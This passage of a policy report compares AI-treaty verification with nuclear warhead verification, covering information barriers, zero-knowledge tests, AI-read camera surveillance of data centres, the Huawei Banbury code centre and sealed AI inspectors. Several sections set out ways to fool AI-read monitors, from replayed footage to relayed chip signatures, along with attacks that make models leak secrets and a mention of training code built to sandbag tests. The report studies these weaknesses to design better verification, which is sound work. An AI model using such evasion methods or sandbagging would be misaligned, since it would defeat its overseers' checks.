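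Shea (2008), who ran the IAEA's side, describes the options in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The agency could have accepted only material in unclassified forms or, at the other extreme, followed each warhead from the moment it left its missile. The parties chose to accept classified objects without trying to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads, because confirming that would have raised far greater security concerns. They also assumed that losing about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could be strategically important. As with the AI chips, checking about 300 containers would give a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation on that scale.

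### Three measurements behind a barrier

One method checks attributes, which are agreed properties that weapon material should have. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), a paper by American, Russian and IAEA specialists, sets out the design.

1. The Prover puts a closed container into a shielded chamber, where a detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming out. Plutonium emits a characteristic pattern, which shows whether any is present.
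2. Software uses the same pattern to estimate the ratio of two isotopes, plutonium-240 and plutonium-239. A ratio below 0.1 counts as weapons-grade.
3. A second detector counts neutrons that arrive almost together, as they do when a nucleus splits. Combined with the isotope data, this count gives the mass of plutonium, which the software compares with a minimum.
4. For each of the three tests, the machine shows a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure.

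The isotope threshold reveals little, because the difference between weapons-grade and reactor-grade plutonium is public knowledge. The mass threshold is more sensitive, because a figure close to the true mass would reveal part of the design. Langner and colleagues left it to be set for each stock of material. Yan and Glaser report that the Russian-built prototype used 2 kilograms. They also note that the United States has declassified the fact that all its plutonium pits (the cores of its weapons) contain at least 500 grams, so a 500-gram threshold for American pits would reveal nothing new.

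A low threshold protects the secret but leaves room for cheating. Suppose a pit contains 4 kilograms and the threshold is 2. The Prover could remove 1.9 kilograms and still get a green light. Doing this three times would yield 5.7 kilograms, more than the 4 kilograms that the United States has acknowledged is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that once the parties fix the thresholds, the Prover knows exactly which diversions will go unnoticed. An AI developer could likewise stop just short of a cap on training compute.

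The readings stay behind an information barrier, a combination of hardware and procedures that releases only the answer. In the design of Langner and colleagues, metal shielding blocks stray signals, the program sits in memory that nobody can rewrite, and the machine stores readings in memory that empties when it loses power. There is no hard drive, and the operator has only a few simple switches. If anyone opens the machine during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power, which erases the readings.

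The machine also has an open mode, in which the Verifier can see the raw data from an unclassified piece of plutonium and check the results. The measuring electronics receive no signal about which mode is on, so a machine that measures correctly in open mode should also do so in secure mode. But two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers couldn't see diagnostic information. Inspectors also had to test the machine on material that might be quite unlike the secret items, because measuring a secret item in open mode would reveal the information the machine is meant to protect.

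The initiative ended before anyone used the method. Shea says the two governments were close to a model agreement in November 2001, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less supportive. Russian and American scientists kept working and demonstrated the prototype in June 2009 at Sarov, Russia, on plutonium samples of several kilograms.

### Comparing with a trusted warhead

In the template method, inspectors record a detailed radiation fingerprint of one trusted warhead and compare every other item of that type with it rather than with thresholds. Removing 1.9 kilograms from a pit should change the fingerprint, so this kind of cheating becomes much harder.

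The fingerprint can be simple. TRIS, a system from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, uses only 16 numbers, one for each band of gamma-ray energy, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). An earlier version has confirmed the identities of pits in containers at Pantex, an American weapons plant, since 1994. Yan and Glaser describe a blind test in which another American system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components.

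Templates also need an information barrier, and someone has to keep the stored fingerprint secret between inspections. The more basic problem is that the Prover could supply a fake as the trusted warhead, and every copy of the fake would then match the reference.

One solution is for the Verifier to pick the reference warhead at random from missiles on active duty, since a state is unlikely to rely on missiles with dummy warheads. If 5 per cent of them did carry dummies, the Verifier would still have a 95 per cent chance of picking a real warhead. The Verifier would then have to track the warhead from the missile to the detector to make sure the Prover didn't swap it.

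### Between the object and the reading

Suppose the Prover casts a 2.1-kilogram lump from weapons-grade plutonium that has never been part of a weapon and puts it in the attribute machine. All three lights turn green, and all three readings are correct. The software has no bugs and nobody has forged the data. But if the treaty requires the Prover to dismantle warheads, the green lights don't show that it has dismantled one.

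Detectors record gamma rays and neutrons, but whether an object is a nuclear warhead depends on facts absent from those readings, such as its history and how its parts fit together. Comparing the readings with a template, recorded from an earlier object, can establish that the two objects are alike, but evidence that the earlier one was a genuine warhead has to come from elsewhere.

Even physical measurement is harder when the Verifier can't look inside. Langner and colleagues warn that heavily shielded containers can drastically reduce and alter the radiation that reaches the detectors. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) therefore assesses techniques by how well they characterise an item whose arrangement the inspector doesn't fully know.

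In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site, where the British played the part of a state dismantling its warheads. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a report by the two countries, says that security rules kept the hosts from explaining how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals or the radiation detector would work. They also worried that the hosts might be able to falsify the result, and they left without a suitable inspection plan.

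*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines cryptographic commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to track declared warheads without disclosing sensitive operational data. Such a system could show that a state's records were consistent and that its declared warheads stayed within a limit, but someone would still have to check that a container listed as holding a warhead held one.

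### Whose electronics?

Both sides also have reasons to distrust the machine. The Verifier may fear a hidden switch that turns the light green for a fake warhead, and the Prover may fear a hidden channel that leaks the warhead's design.

*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, American and Russian experts would examine it by methods they wouldn't disclose. They might reject it without giving a reason, or never return it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure they hadn't tampered with it. If the Prover supplies the machine instead, the inspectors are the ones who have to check it. *Vintage Verification* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017) points out that the TRIS manual still requires the Prover to supply it, because the manual puts secrecy first. The Trilateral working group decided that all three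 parties should design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they had settled how.

Britain and Norway began trying joint design in 2007. Their battery-powered device checks only whether the share of plutonium-239 is above a threshold. They tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then improved the analysis and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in low-level code close to what the processor runs, to find out which would be easier to inspect. Both countries call the device a research tool and say using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

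Another approach is to use electronics simple enough to examine. The processor in TRIS has about 4 million transistors. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* describes a prototype built around the 6502, a processor from the early days of home computing with about 4,200 transistors. According to the paper, no viable and widely accepted system has emerged after almost thirty years of research.

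### Never recording the secret

If nobody can fully trust a machine that holds a secret, it might be better to build one that never holds it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them to check that she has been honest. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets.

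If each bag held 37 marbles and each bucket 8,120, Bob counts 8,157 in both. He learns that the bags held the same number of marbles but not what that number was. If Alice had put extra marbles in one bucket to hide a difference between the bags, she would have gone undetected only if Bob left that pair until last, a one-in-ten chance.

For warheads, the inspectors use neutrons instead of marbles. They fire a beam through the object at a row of detectors, which are tubes of gel where a visible bubble forms when a sufficiently energetic neutron interacts with a droplet. Beforehand, the Prover secretly preloads each tube with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead would bring it to an agreed total. If that total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead would add 300 bubbles at a certain position, the Prover preloads 700 there. A genuine item then brings the count to about 1,000 at every position, as if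 nothing had been in the beam. An item that adds 400 bubbles at that position instead of 300 brings the count to 1,100, an excess well above the random variation of about 32.

The Prover could cheat by preparing a false preload to match a fake, so the Verifier decides at random which preload goes with which item. With one genuine reference and one fake, the Prover has an even chance of escaping detection in each round. The chance of escaping five times in a row is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the Verifier's confidence after five rounds at 95 per cent.

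More generally, let *n* be the number of items, including the reference, and β the chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed. A Prover with *n* − 1 fakes escapes with a probability of at most

1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten items and a β of 0.1, this comes to 19 per cent for a single round.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the full version of the proposal by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, relied on computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) reported the first physical test in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. In place of warheads, they used patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, and they used seven detectors, each with a total of about 1,200 bubbles. The table gives the chance that a genuine item would produce a result at least as uneven as the measured one.

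| Item tested | Chance for a genuine item |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern swapped left to right | practically zero |
| One steel cube added | practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The parties still have to agree on a threshold for rejecting an item. The last fake would pass if they rejected only results that a genuine item would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. A 5 per cent threshold would catch it but also reject one genuine item in twenty. More testing would reduce both errors.

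Philippe and colleagues tested the cubes from one direction, at one neutron energy, and without nuclear material. Their method protects the secret only if the Prover is honest, because a fake tested against a genuine preload leaves a visible pattern. This may deter cheating. The method removes the need to trust a computer with the secret, but it still requires a genuine reference warhead whose origin is known.

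I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing* reports on a later, related system by physicist Areg Danagoulian and his team. The system scrambles the measurement physically, before any electronics can record it, but identical warheads still give identical scrambled results.

### From warheads to models

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws fairly hopeful conclusions from the nuclear record. Baker reviewed treaties on non-proliferation, arms limitation and nuclear tests, and found that the strongest verification system for each kind of treaty had no known major failures. Weaker early systems did fail, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Baker recommends developing ways to inspect AI chips without exposing their users' secrets, and starting with a limited verification system that governments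 can expand quickly when they want to. Mayhew draws a similar lesson from the Trilateral Initiative, that engineers should do the technical work early because political support may not last until they finish.

But the successes Baker describes came largely from counting missiles, accounting for nuclear material and detecting explosions. The part of nuclear verification most like a sealed AI audit is confirming that an object is a warhead without revealing its design, and no treaty has yet relied on a machine to do this.

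A Verifier can compare two AI models more easily than two warheads, because comparing hashes involves no random noise, shielding or manufacturing differences. Harack and colleagues reject the common view that digital verification is harder than physical verification, and point out that cryptography already secures the Internet worldwide. The Verifier still needs a trusted reference, though, and taking it from a randomly chosen machine in service would be the equivalent of taking a warhead off a missile.

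AI hardware also has the physical gap, because a chip's signature doesn't prove where the chip is. A modern AI chip is likely to be harder to trust than the 6502, since it has tens of billions of transistors compared with the 6502's 4,200. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes having several different trusted machines repeat the same computation, so that a hidden function in one of them wouldn't be enough to deceive the Verifier.

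The comparison doesn't extend to counting. A warhead is a single object that takes scarce material and a large industry to make, so dismantling one leaves the state with one fewer. A model is a file that can be copied. If a treaty required the Prover to delete a dangerous model, inspectors could watch it disappear from every declared data centre, and a copy could still survive on a few hard drives elsewhere. This is one reason Harack and colleagues and Baker both concentrate on chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Counting chips can limit how widely the Prover runs a forbidden model, but can't show that the Prover no longer has it.

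## Cameras whose footage is read by AI

Counting chips is useful only if they stay where the inspectors counted them. Rules such as "no chip leaves this hall" or "nobody opens this rack" are about physical events, which a log of computations may not record. A camera can record some of these events, and an AI evaluator can then read the footage without a person watching it.

### Guarding a data centre

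Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech way to track AI chips that could start immediately. Inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure the chips aren't removed. This needs no new hardware in the chips, but the Prover has to let inspectors in.

A data hall might have two doors and a loading bay, with cameras covering these exits and the aisles between the racks. The Prover files a signed list of planned repairs. If the list says that a technician will replace a server in rack 212 between 14:00 and 14:30, and the footage shows exactly that, the AI evaluator reports nothing. If someone opens rack 340 at 03:00 and the list has no entry for it, the evaluator raises an alarm.

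An AI chip fits in a rucksack, and footage of a technician leaving with a rucksack does not show what is inside. Instead of banning the removal of chips, the parties would do better to ban actions that a camera can record, such as bringing a bag into the hall or opening a rack outside a declared repair. These rules are easier to check, but they are stricter than their purpose requires because they also ban harmless actions, such as bringing in a lunch bag.

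Sometimes a simpler sensor is better than a camera. Nuclear inspectors put seals on containers and equipment, and use laser curtains, which detect anything that crosses into a defined area. The IAEA had laser curtains at five facilities in four countries by the end of 2024. A seal on a rack door or a laser across an aisle produces a signal that needs very little interpretation. Camera footage can then help explain why someone broke the seal or crossed the beam.

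### Nuclear surveillance footage

The IAEA has far more experience of this kind of monitoring than anyone in AI governance. In 2021 it ran more than 1,300 surveillance cameras day and night at nuclear facilities. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* reports that an inspector needs several working days to review one month of video from some facilities. The agency's older software could detect scene changes, black images and missing scenes. *Using deep machine learning to conduct object-based identification and motion detection* explains that inspectors had to find most of the important events by eye, which was slow and prone to error.

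In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (2024), Thomas, Pollack and colleagues describe the agency's newer approach. They trained neural networks for one task, detecting when workers at CANDU plants (which use a Canadian reactor design) move casks of spent fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage. The cameras send their images to dedicated servers, which process them and flag possible movements in the inspectors' review software. The software can also fill in a report template with the detected activities. An inspector then examines and interprets the flagged events.

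Thomas and colleagues, who all work for the IAEA, call the system's accuracy "far superior" to that of motion detection, which is a fairly weak baseline because it reacts to anything that moves. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised AI review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It reported a substantial saving in inspectors' time but gave no figure.

Inspectors at Euratom, which runs the European Union's nuclear inspections, trained an AI tool to help review camera footage. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool cut the events needing close manual review from 700 in six months to 11. The inspectors still decide what the footage shows.

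This reduction matters for secrecy as well as cost. A state that would never let foreigners watch six months of video from its data centre might let them watch 11 short clips.

The Joint Research Centre adds that the tool still spots everything that matters, but this is much harder to establish. Finding all of ten real events in test footage would be weak evidence, because a tool that misses a quarter of events would also find all ten about 6 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the tool misses fewer than 1 per cent of events, testers would need to see it catch about 300 real events without a miss.

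Cask movements are routine, so inspectors can collect plenty of examples, but nobody has 300 recordings of AI chip thefts. Testers would have to stage the thefts or generate artificial footage of them. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarizes a January 2025 workshop, recommends experimenting with artificial data while checking how well it works in real conditions.

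Developers can reduce missed events by setting the system to raise alarms more readily, but this also produces more false alarms for people to review. An IAEA presentation on AI and nuclear technology lists penalising misses as a requirement for surveillance. The workshop summary says that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a state is complying.

### Phone and seatbelt cameras in Australia

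There are fuller figures for road cameras in the Australian states of Queensland and Victoria. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and image-recognition software looks for drivers using phones and people who aren't wearing seatbelts properly. The figures below come from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) and the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) report *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026).

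| Stage | Queensland, 2024 | Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Examined by AI | 208.4 million assessments | 1,000 of every 1,000 vehicles photographed |
| Checked by the contractor's staff | 2.7 million | 147 |
| Sent to the authority that decides | 137,000 | 7 |
| Fined | 114,000 | 6 |

People make the final decision in both states. In Queensland, someone at the camera company checks each photo that the AI flags, and then two officials at the state revenue office decide whether to issue a fine. In Victoria, several of the contractor's staff check an image, and two of them judge it independently, before the police decide. Drivers can contest the fine in court.

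The AI spared people 98.7 per cent of the checks in Queensland and about 85 per cent in Victoria. These figures can't be used to judge which AI is better, because Queensland's is a share of assessments, and the software can assess the same photo more than once, while Victoria's is a share of vehicles. The two systems look almost identical when compared by flags per fine, with about 24 each.

If the software had issued the fines itself, roughly 23 out of 24 would have gone to people whom the human reviewers let off. Some of those people may have been guilty. Staff in Victoria can reject an image when they aren't sure what it shows, and VAGO reproduces a picture of a wallet that could pass for a phone. If every flag that didn't lead to a fine counts as a false alarm, Queensland's false-alarm rate is about 1.2 per cent. The Queensland Audit Office explains that the large number of human checks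 lets the company test more of the AI's results while the AI becomes more accurate.

These numbers don't measure the AI's recall. Queensland's software filtered out 205.7 million assessments, and the only way to find out how many offences were among them is for people to check a sample. Privacy rules make this harder in Victoria, where the contractor has to delete a photo that the AI rejects within 24 hours, or within six months if the authorities need it for monitoring. The department in charge retrieved some images to test the AI's accuracy, but broke the rules by keeping them too long.

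A treaty would create the same conflict. To measure what the evaluator misses, the Verifier needs the footage in which the evaluator found nothing, which is also the footage the Prover has the best excuse to delete.

VAGO also found a problem that digital verification could easily have prevented. In March 2024 the department approved a change to the AI software, and the contractor tried it on two cameras, but the records stop after May. The department couldn't be certain which software the cameras were running until a new version replaced it in December 2025. Remote attestation would have identified the software.

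### From frames to events

A data centre's cameras run continuously, so small error rates produce a lot of alarms. A thousand cameras that each record one frame a second produce

1,000 × 86,400 = 86.4 million frames a day.

If the evaluator wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of them, it raises 8,640 false alarms. At one minute each, these would take 144 hours to review, or a day's work for 18 people. At Queensland's rate of 1.2 per cent, it would raise about a million false alarms. As with text screening, nearly all the alarms will be false if real violations are rare.

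Counting events instead of frames makes the review more manageable. If the evaluator misreads a reflection on a rack door in one frame, it will probably keep misreading it until the light changes. If each mistake lasts a minute, the 8,640 flagged frames come from only 144 events, which one person could review in under two and a half hours.

The evaluator could also wait for three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If mistakes in successive frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.0001³, or one in a trillion, and the whole site would have a false alarm about once in 32 years. But a reflection that causes mistakes for a full minute would still set off an alarm every time. The benefit depends on how the mistakes cluster, which can't be worked out from the error rate per frame.

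Grouping affects recall as well. A theft that takes 30 seconds appears in 30 frames. Even if the evaluator recognised it in only one frame out of five, the chance of missing it in all 30 would be about 0.1 per cent, again assuming independence. But if the technician's back hides the server throughout, the evaluator will miss the theft in every frame. The Prover can also exploit the rule about three frames in a row, because an action that takes less than two seconds can't appear in three frames.

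### General video models

The nuclear and road systems look for what their designers specified in advance. A general video model could follow a plain-language instruction such as "report anyone who opens a rack without a repair on the list", and might notice something nobody had thought to specify. The workshop summary suggests that the IAEA explore such models for detecting unexpected movements, and notes that they can give useful results with little labelled data. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues tried related tools on images collected during a training exercise. The software processed the images overnight, and the researchers showed participants the results on the last day. The participants liked searching by typing a description, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how many events the tools would miss.

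Scores on public tests of video models are also weak evidence of how the models would perform as guards. A typical test pairs a clip with a question that can be answered from it, then reports the share of correct answers. Surveillance footage may contain nothing to find. If one theft takes place in a year, a model that labels every hour "nothing happened" is right for 8,759 of 8,760 hours, an accuracy of 99.99 per cent, but its recall is zero because it misses the only theft.

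Long footage is also difficult because many models can process only a limited number of frames at once. A model that samples 1,000 frames from a full day gets one every 86 seconds, so a 20-second theft has only a 23 per cent chance of appearing in a sampled frame. The Verifier can divide the day into short clips, but this takes more computing and can separate related events, such as a server coming off its rack at noon and leaving the building at midnight.

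The order of events can also decide whether someone broke a rule. Suppose an inspector must seal every crate before it leaves the hall. If someone carries a crate out and the inspector seals it afterwards, the footage contains both expected events, but in the wrong order. The parties could use the model only to identify each event and give its time, and have ordinary code compare the times. This would be easier for the model than following the whole sequence.

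Even a test designed around these difficulties would usually lack an adversary, because the people in ordinary videos aren't trying to fool the model. A cheating Prover could rehearse a theft in front of a copy of the evaluator until the copy raised no alarm.

### Beyond the camera's view

Better models can reduce misreading, but they can't recover what the camera never recorded. The Victorian contract requires clear, usable images of at least 95 per cent of passing cars, so the contractor can meet its target while one car in twenty goes unchecked. At that minimum, an AI that caught 90 per cent of the offences in the usable images would catch about 86 per cent of all offences (0.95 × 0.90), and even a perfect AI would catch only 95 per cent.

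Drivers on a road can't easily arrange to be in the missing 5 per cent, but the Prover in a data centre knows the building and can work out where the blind spots are. An open rack door or a stack of boxes can create a new one. Overlapping cameras help, and inspectors can walk through the hall to look for gaps, but the Prover can move things after they leave.

Equipment also fails. The IAEA reports that its digital surveillance, electronic seals and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time they were needed, measured by failures per use. Even if only one camera in a thousand is out of action at any moment, a site with a thousand cameras will usually have about one blind area. The Prover may be able to choose where it is and blame a power fault. The parties need to decide beforehand how long a gap in footage must last to count as a violation or trigger an inspection.

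A staged scene can deceive an evaluator that reads every frame correctly. For example, a technician could take a faulty server out for repair and bring back an empty case that looks the same, while the real chips are used in a secret data centre. The evaluator would correctly report that one server went out and one came in, but the footage would not show whether the chips came back.

The chips could supply some of the missing evidence. After the repair, the Verifier could ask each chip in the rack to sign a new random message, which an empty case couldn't do. But the Prover could send the message over a cable to the stolen chips and return their genuine signatures. Scher and Thiergart discuss estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to servers in known places. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within a millisecond can't be more than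 150 kilometres away. It can't be on another continent, but it could be in the warehouse next door. To rule that out, the Verifier needs a physical inspection to confirm that no hidden cable leaves the hall.

### What a signature on the footage proves

A Prover might also replace the footage of a theft with footage from an earlier night. Signing the footage at the sensor makes this much harder. A protected chip inside the camera holds a private key and signs each frame as the sensor records it, together with the time, a running number and the hash of the previous frame. If the Prover changes a frame, it no longer matches its signature. Removing a frame is also detectable, because the hash signed with the next frame won't match the frame that now comes before it.

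The running number can't show that the latest frames are missing, because a record that stops early still has every number up to that point. The camera should therefore send its newest hash to the Verifier every few seconds. The footage itself can stay inside the perimeter until the evaluator reads it.

The IAEA workshop warned that generative AI can produce false images and video on an unprecedented scale, and an evaluator may well fail to recognise them. Signing the footage protects against even a flawless fake, because a forger can't produce a valid signature without the camera's key.

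The signature proves that a device with this key produced these frames in this order and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the device was pointing at the right hall. The Prover could put a high-resolution screen in front of the lens and play a recording of an undisturbed room. The camera would still produce a valid signature, with the correct time, for every frame. The Prover could also move the camera to a replica of the hall.

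The Verifier could make this harder by making a few lamps in the hall flash in a random pattern. A recording from last week wouldn't contain today's pattern. The Prover would have to add the flashes to the false picture almost instantly, with believable reflections and shadows that are consistent across every camera that can see the lamps. That would be difficult, but a state with a large budget might be able to do it with modern graphics software.

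A tamper-proof housing and a seal on the mounting protect a camera from being moved or covered, as long as somebody checks them. Inspectors would therefore have to return from time to time to examine the seals and compare each camera's picture with the hall itself.

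## Secret code examined by people or by AI in a closed facility

Harack and colleagues think that an inspector using only human senses in a data centre, such as one checking a camera's seal, is exceedingly unlikely to pick up highly sensitive information. An inspector who reads the Prover's training code would see some of the Prover's most valuable secrets. But for many rules, software can decide only the easy cases, so someone has to examine the material behind the doubtful ones.

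### Huawei's code in Banbury

Britain spent more than a decade having people examine secret code in a closed facility. In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei, which makes equipment for telephone and broadband networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. The government, in effect the Verifier, wanted to know whether Huawei's equipment endangered national security, while Huawei, in effect the Prover, wanted to protect its source code.

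Huawei owned the centre and, according to Verdict, paid for its operation. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed the work. Staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they got it, typically for six months. One recruit failed the vetting in 2018 and had to leave.

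When the centre moved in 2018, its new building had to satisfy both Britain and Huawei. British security teams checked it, and Huawei's head office approved it to hold all the company's source code, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Staff could do the core work only inside the building, so the pandemic slowed it. The centre, which had 39 staff at the end of 2020, still produced 30 reports that year.

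The Oversight Board began work in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei's British business, the centre, the government and the network operators. It worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could act independently of Huawei's head office. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the board accepted that the centre could, although six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre had requested in 2020 arrived late. The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine.

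### The code inspected and the code installed

The staff in Banbury read source code, which programmers write, but British networks ran binaries, the machine-readable files that a program called a compiler makes from source code. Huawei supplied both, and the centre had to confirm that they matched.

The NCSC therefore wanted "repeatable builds", according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, which covered the board's 2018 findings. A build is repeatable if compiling the same source code always produces the same binary. The centre could then compile the code it had read, hash the result and compare it with the hash of the installed software. But if the compiler writes the time of day into the file, the hashes will differ even when the source code is the same.

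In 2020, the centre's tenth year, Huawei met this standard for eight product builds, according to the board's 2021 report. Huawei promised that from December 2020 it would meet the standard for every official release of its network products sold in Britain. Comparing hashes is an ordinary digital check, but it was useful only because people had read the source code.

In 2018 the board said it could provide "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei's equipment, as Commsrisk reported. It gave the same verdict in 2019, when it saw no material progress on the problems it had raised. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* describes a flaw from 2019 that Huawei fixed before anyone could exploit it. By the 2021 report, Huawei was fixing the individual flaws that the centre found, but the board saw no overall improvement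 in the company's engineering quality.

The board also ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause of the defects, according to Li and Soo in the South China Morning Post. A flaw can look the same whether a programmer left it by accident or on purpose, so the board probably based this conclusion on more than the code.

The centre's record is good evidence that people can find serious problems in secret code without taking it out of the building, but weaker evidence that two rival powers could do the same. Britain was a customer that could stop buying, and its own agency had final authority. Britain also received detailed reports of flaws in Huawei's products, and a hostile state could have used those reports to attack the products.

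Even this arrangement was fragile. In July 2020, after the United States tightened sanctions on Huawei, the NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some products and advised operators to stop buying them. In June 2024, TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the board's work had ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it.

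### Assessors who release one bit

Harack and colleagues cite the Banbury centre as a precedent and describe a range of ways to examine secret material, from letting only agreed software access it to letting human assessors explore it freely with the help of the same software. In between, people might see only selected passages or summary statistics. Giving the assessors more freedom lets the Verifier trust the result more, but it also increases the Prover's risk from leaks.

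Human assessors could fill in while engineers develop the automated tests. They could also make an overall judgement that goes beyond narrow checks, or challenge the software's results based on context. Finally, they could take over when the software raises an alarm or the Verifier disputes a particular file.

Under the proposal, the assessor works in the neutral data centre, and the Prover must approve each grant of access. After examining the material, the assessor sends both sides one bit per judgement, meaning "complies" or "violates". Harack and colleagues leave open how to send the bit, but one of their suggestions is a flag visible from far outside the building.

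Even if each verdict conveys only one bit, a series of verdicts can leak a secret. An assessor who secretly works for the Verifier can leak a 256-bit encryption key in 256 false verdicts. Even 20 honest answers can identify one possibility among about a million if the Verifier chooses the questions well. An assessor who can choose the minute within an hour at which to raise the flag can convey almost six more bits. The parties would therefore need to limit the number of verdicts and fix when each one is released.

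The flag controls what leaves the building during the work, but assessors still remember the material afterwards, so Harack and colleagues consider restricting what assessors can do once they have seen it. A moderate restriction would ban former assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years. An extreme one would confine them for years in isolated places that the Prover has verified. They could see the most sensitive material first and spend the rest of their confinement on less sensitive cases. Harack and colleagues think the extreme version is unworkable in most situations, but that some people might accept it to save an important agreement. The moderate version looks weak against a disloyal assessor, who could pass on a secret without taking a banned job.

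A single bit would also have left out most of what made the Banbury reports useful, because the network operators needed to know which flaws to fix, not only that something was wrong. This may matter less for a treaty. The assessor could explain the verdict to the Prover alone, who already knows its own secrets, as long as the explanation didn't reveal the Verifier's test material.

### An AI inspector that forgets

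An AI model could read the same material and then retain none of it. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable model can sometimes serve as a trusted third party, an arrangement they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment.

They illustrate it with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The two agree on a model and a prompt for comparing the amounts. They also agree that each input must be a whole number below a certain size, and that the only possible outputs are "first" and "second". Each then enters a number, and the model answers.

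Cryptography already solves this puzzle with stronger guarantees, but it requires someone to turn the question into a circuit of simple logical steps. Nobody knows how to do that for a question such as "Does this training code contain a trick to make the model do badly on tests?" People can put that question to an AI model in ordinary language.

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions:

- The model must be stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one use to the next.
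- The paths by which information enters and leaves must be fixed, and the users must be able to verify them.
- The model must be good enough at the task and behave as all the parties expect.

One hypothetical example is a model built directly into a chip. The users X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, then put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The model can answer only with a number from 1 to 10, and its memory empties when they cut the power.

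With ordinary checking code, the Verifier can't safely add new questions during an inspection, because each answer reveals more information. This is one of the tightest restrictions on digital verification, and an AI inspector would loosen it. The AI could follow up a suspicion with many questions, take notes, and release only a verdict before the machine erases the rest. The two sides would have to approve the model and its instructions in advance, but they wouldn't need to approve each question.

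Shumailov and colleagues say today's technology meets their conditions only partly. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, for example, have no built-in way to guarantee statelessness, so operators have to isolate them and switch them off and on. The guarantees are also weaker than those of cryptography, partly because ordinary language is imprecise and can't always specify exactly which function the model is supposed to compute.

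### A prototype and its costs

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built and tested a version of this idea. They ran three small language models (7 to 9 billion parameters) under confidential computing on an Nvidia H100 and gave them three tasks. In the first, several parties asked questions about another party's private document. In the second, the parties learned which categories their private lists had in common without seeing each other's lists. In the third, the model answered questions from a private database without revealing which records it had used.

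The researchers used public collections of questions and encyclopedia text, and marked names and similar details as the secrets. The sealed hardware alone did little to protect these secrets, because the models could still repeat them in their answers. Two of the three models revealed a secret almost every time they were attacked with specially designed questions.

The researchers added two defences. They trained the models to resist such questions, and they had another model, Qwen3-8B, check each answer and rewrite any that revealed a secret. These are the results for questions about a private document:

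| Model | Accuracy score without defences | With defences | Leaks under attack without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 100% | 3% |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.81 | 0.80 | 100% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 59% | 2% |

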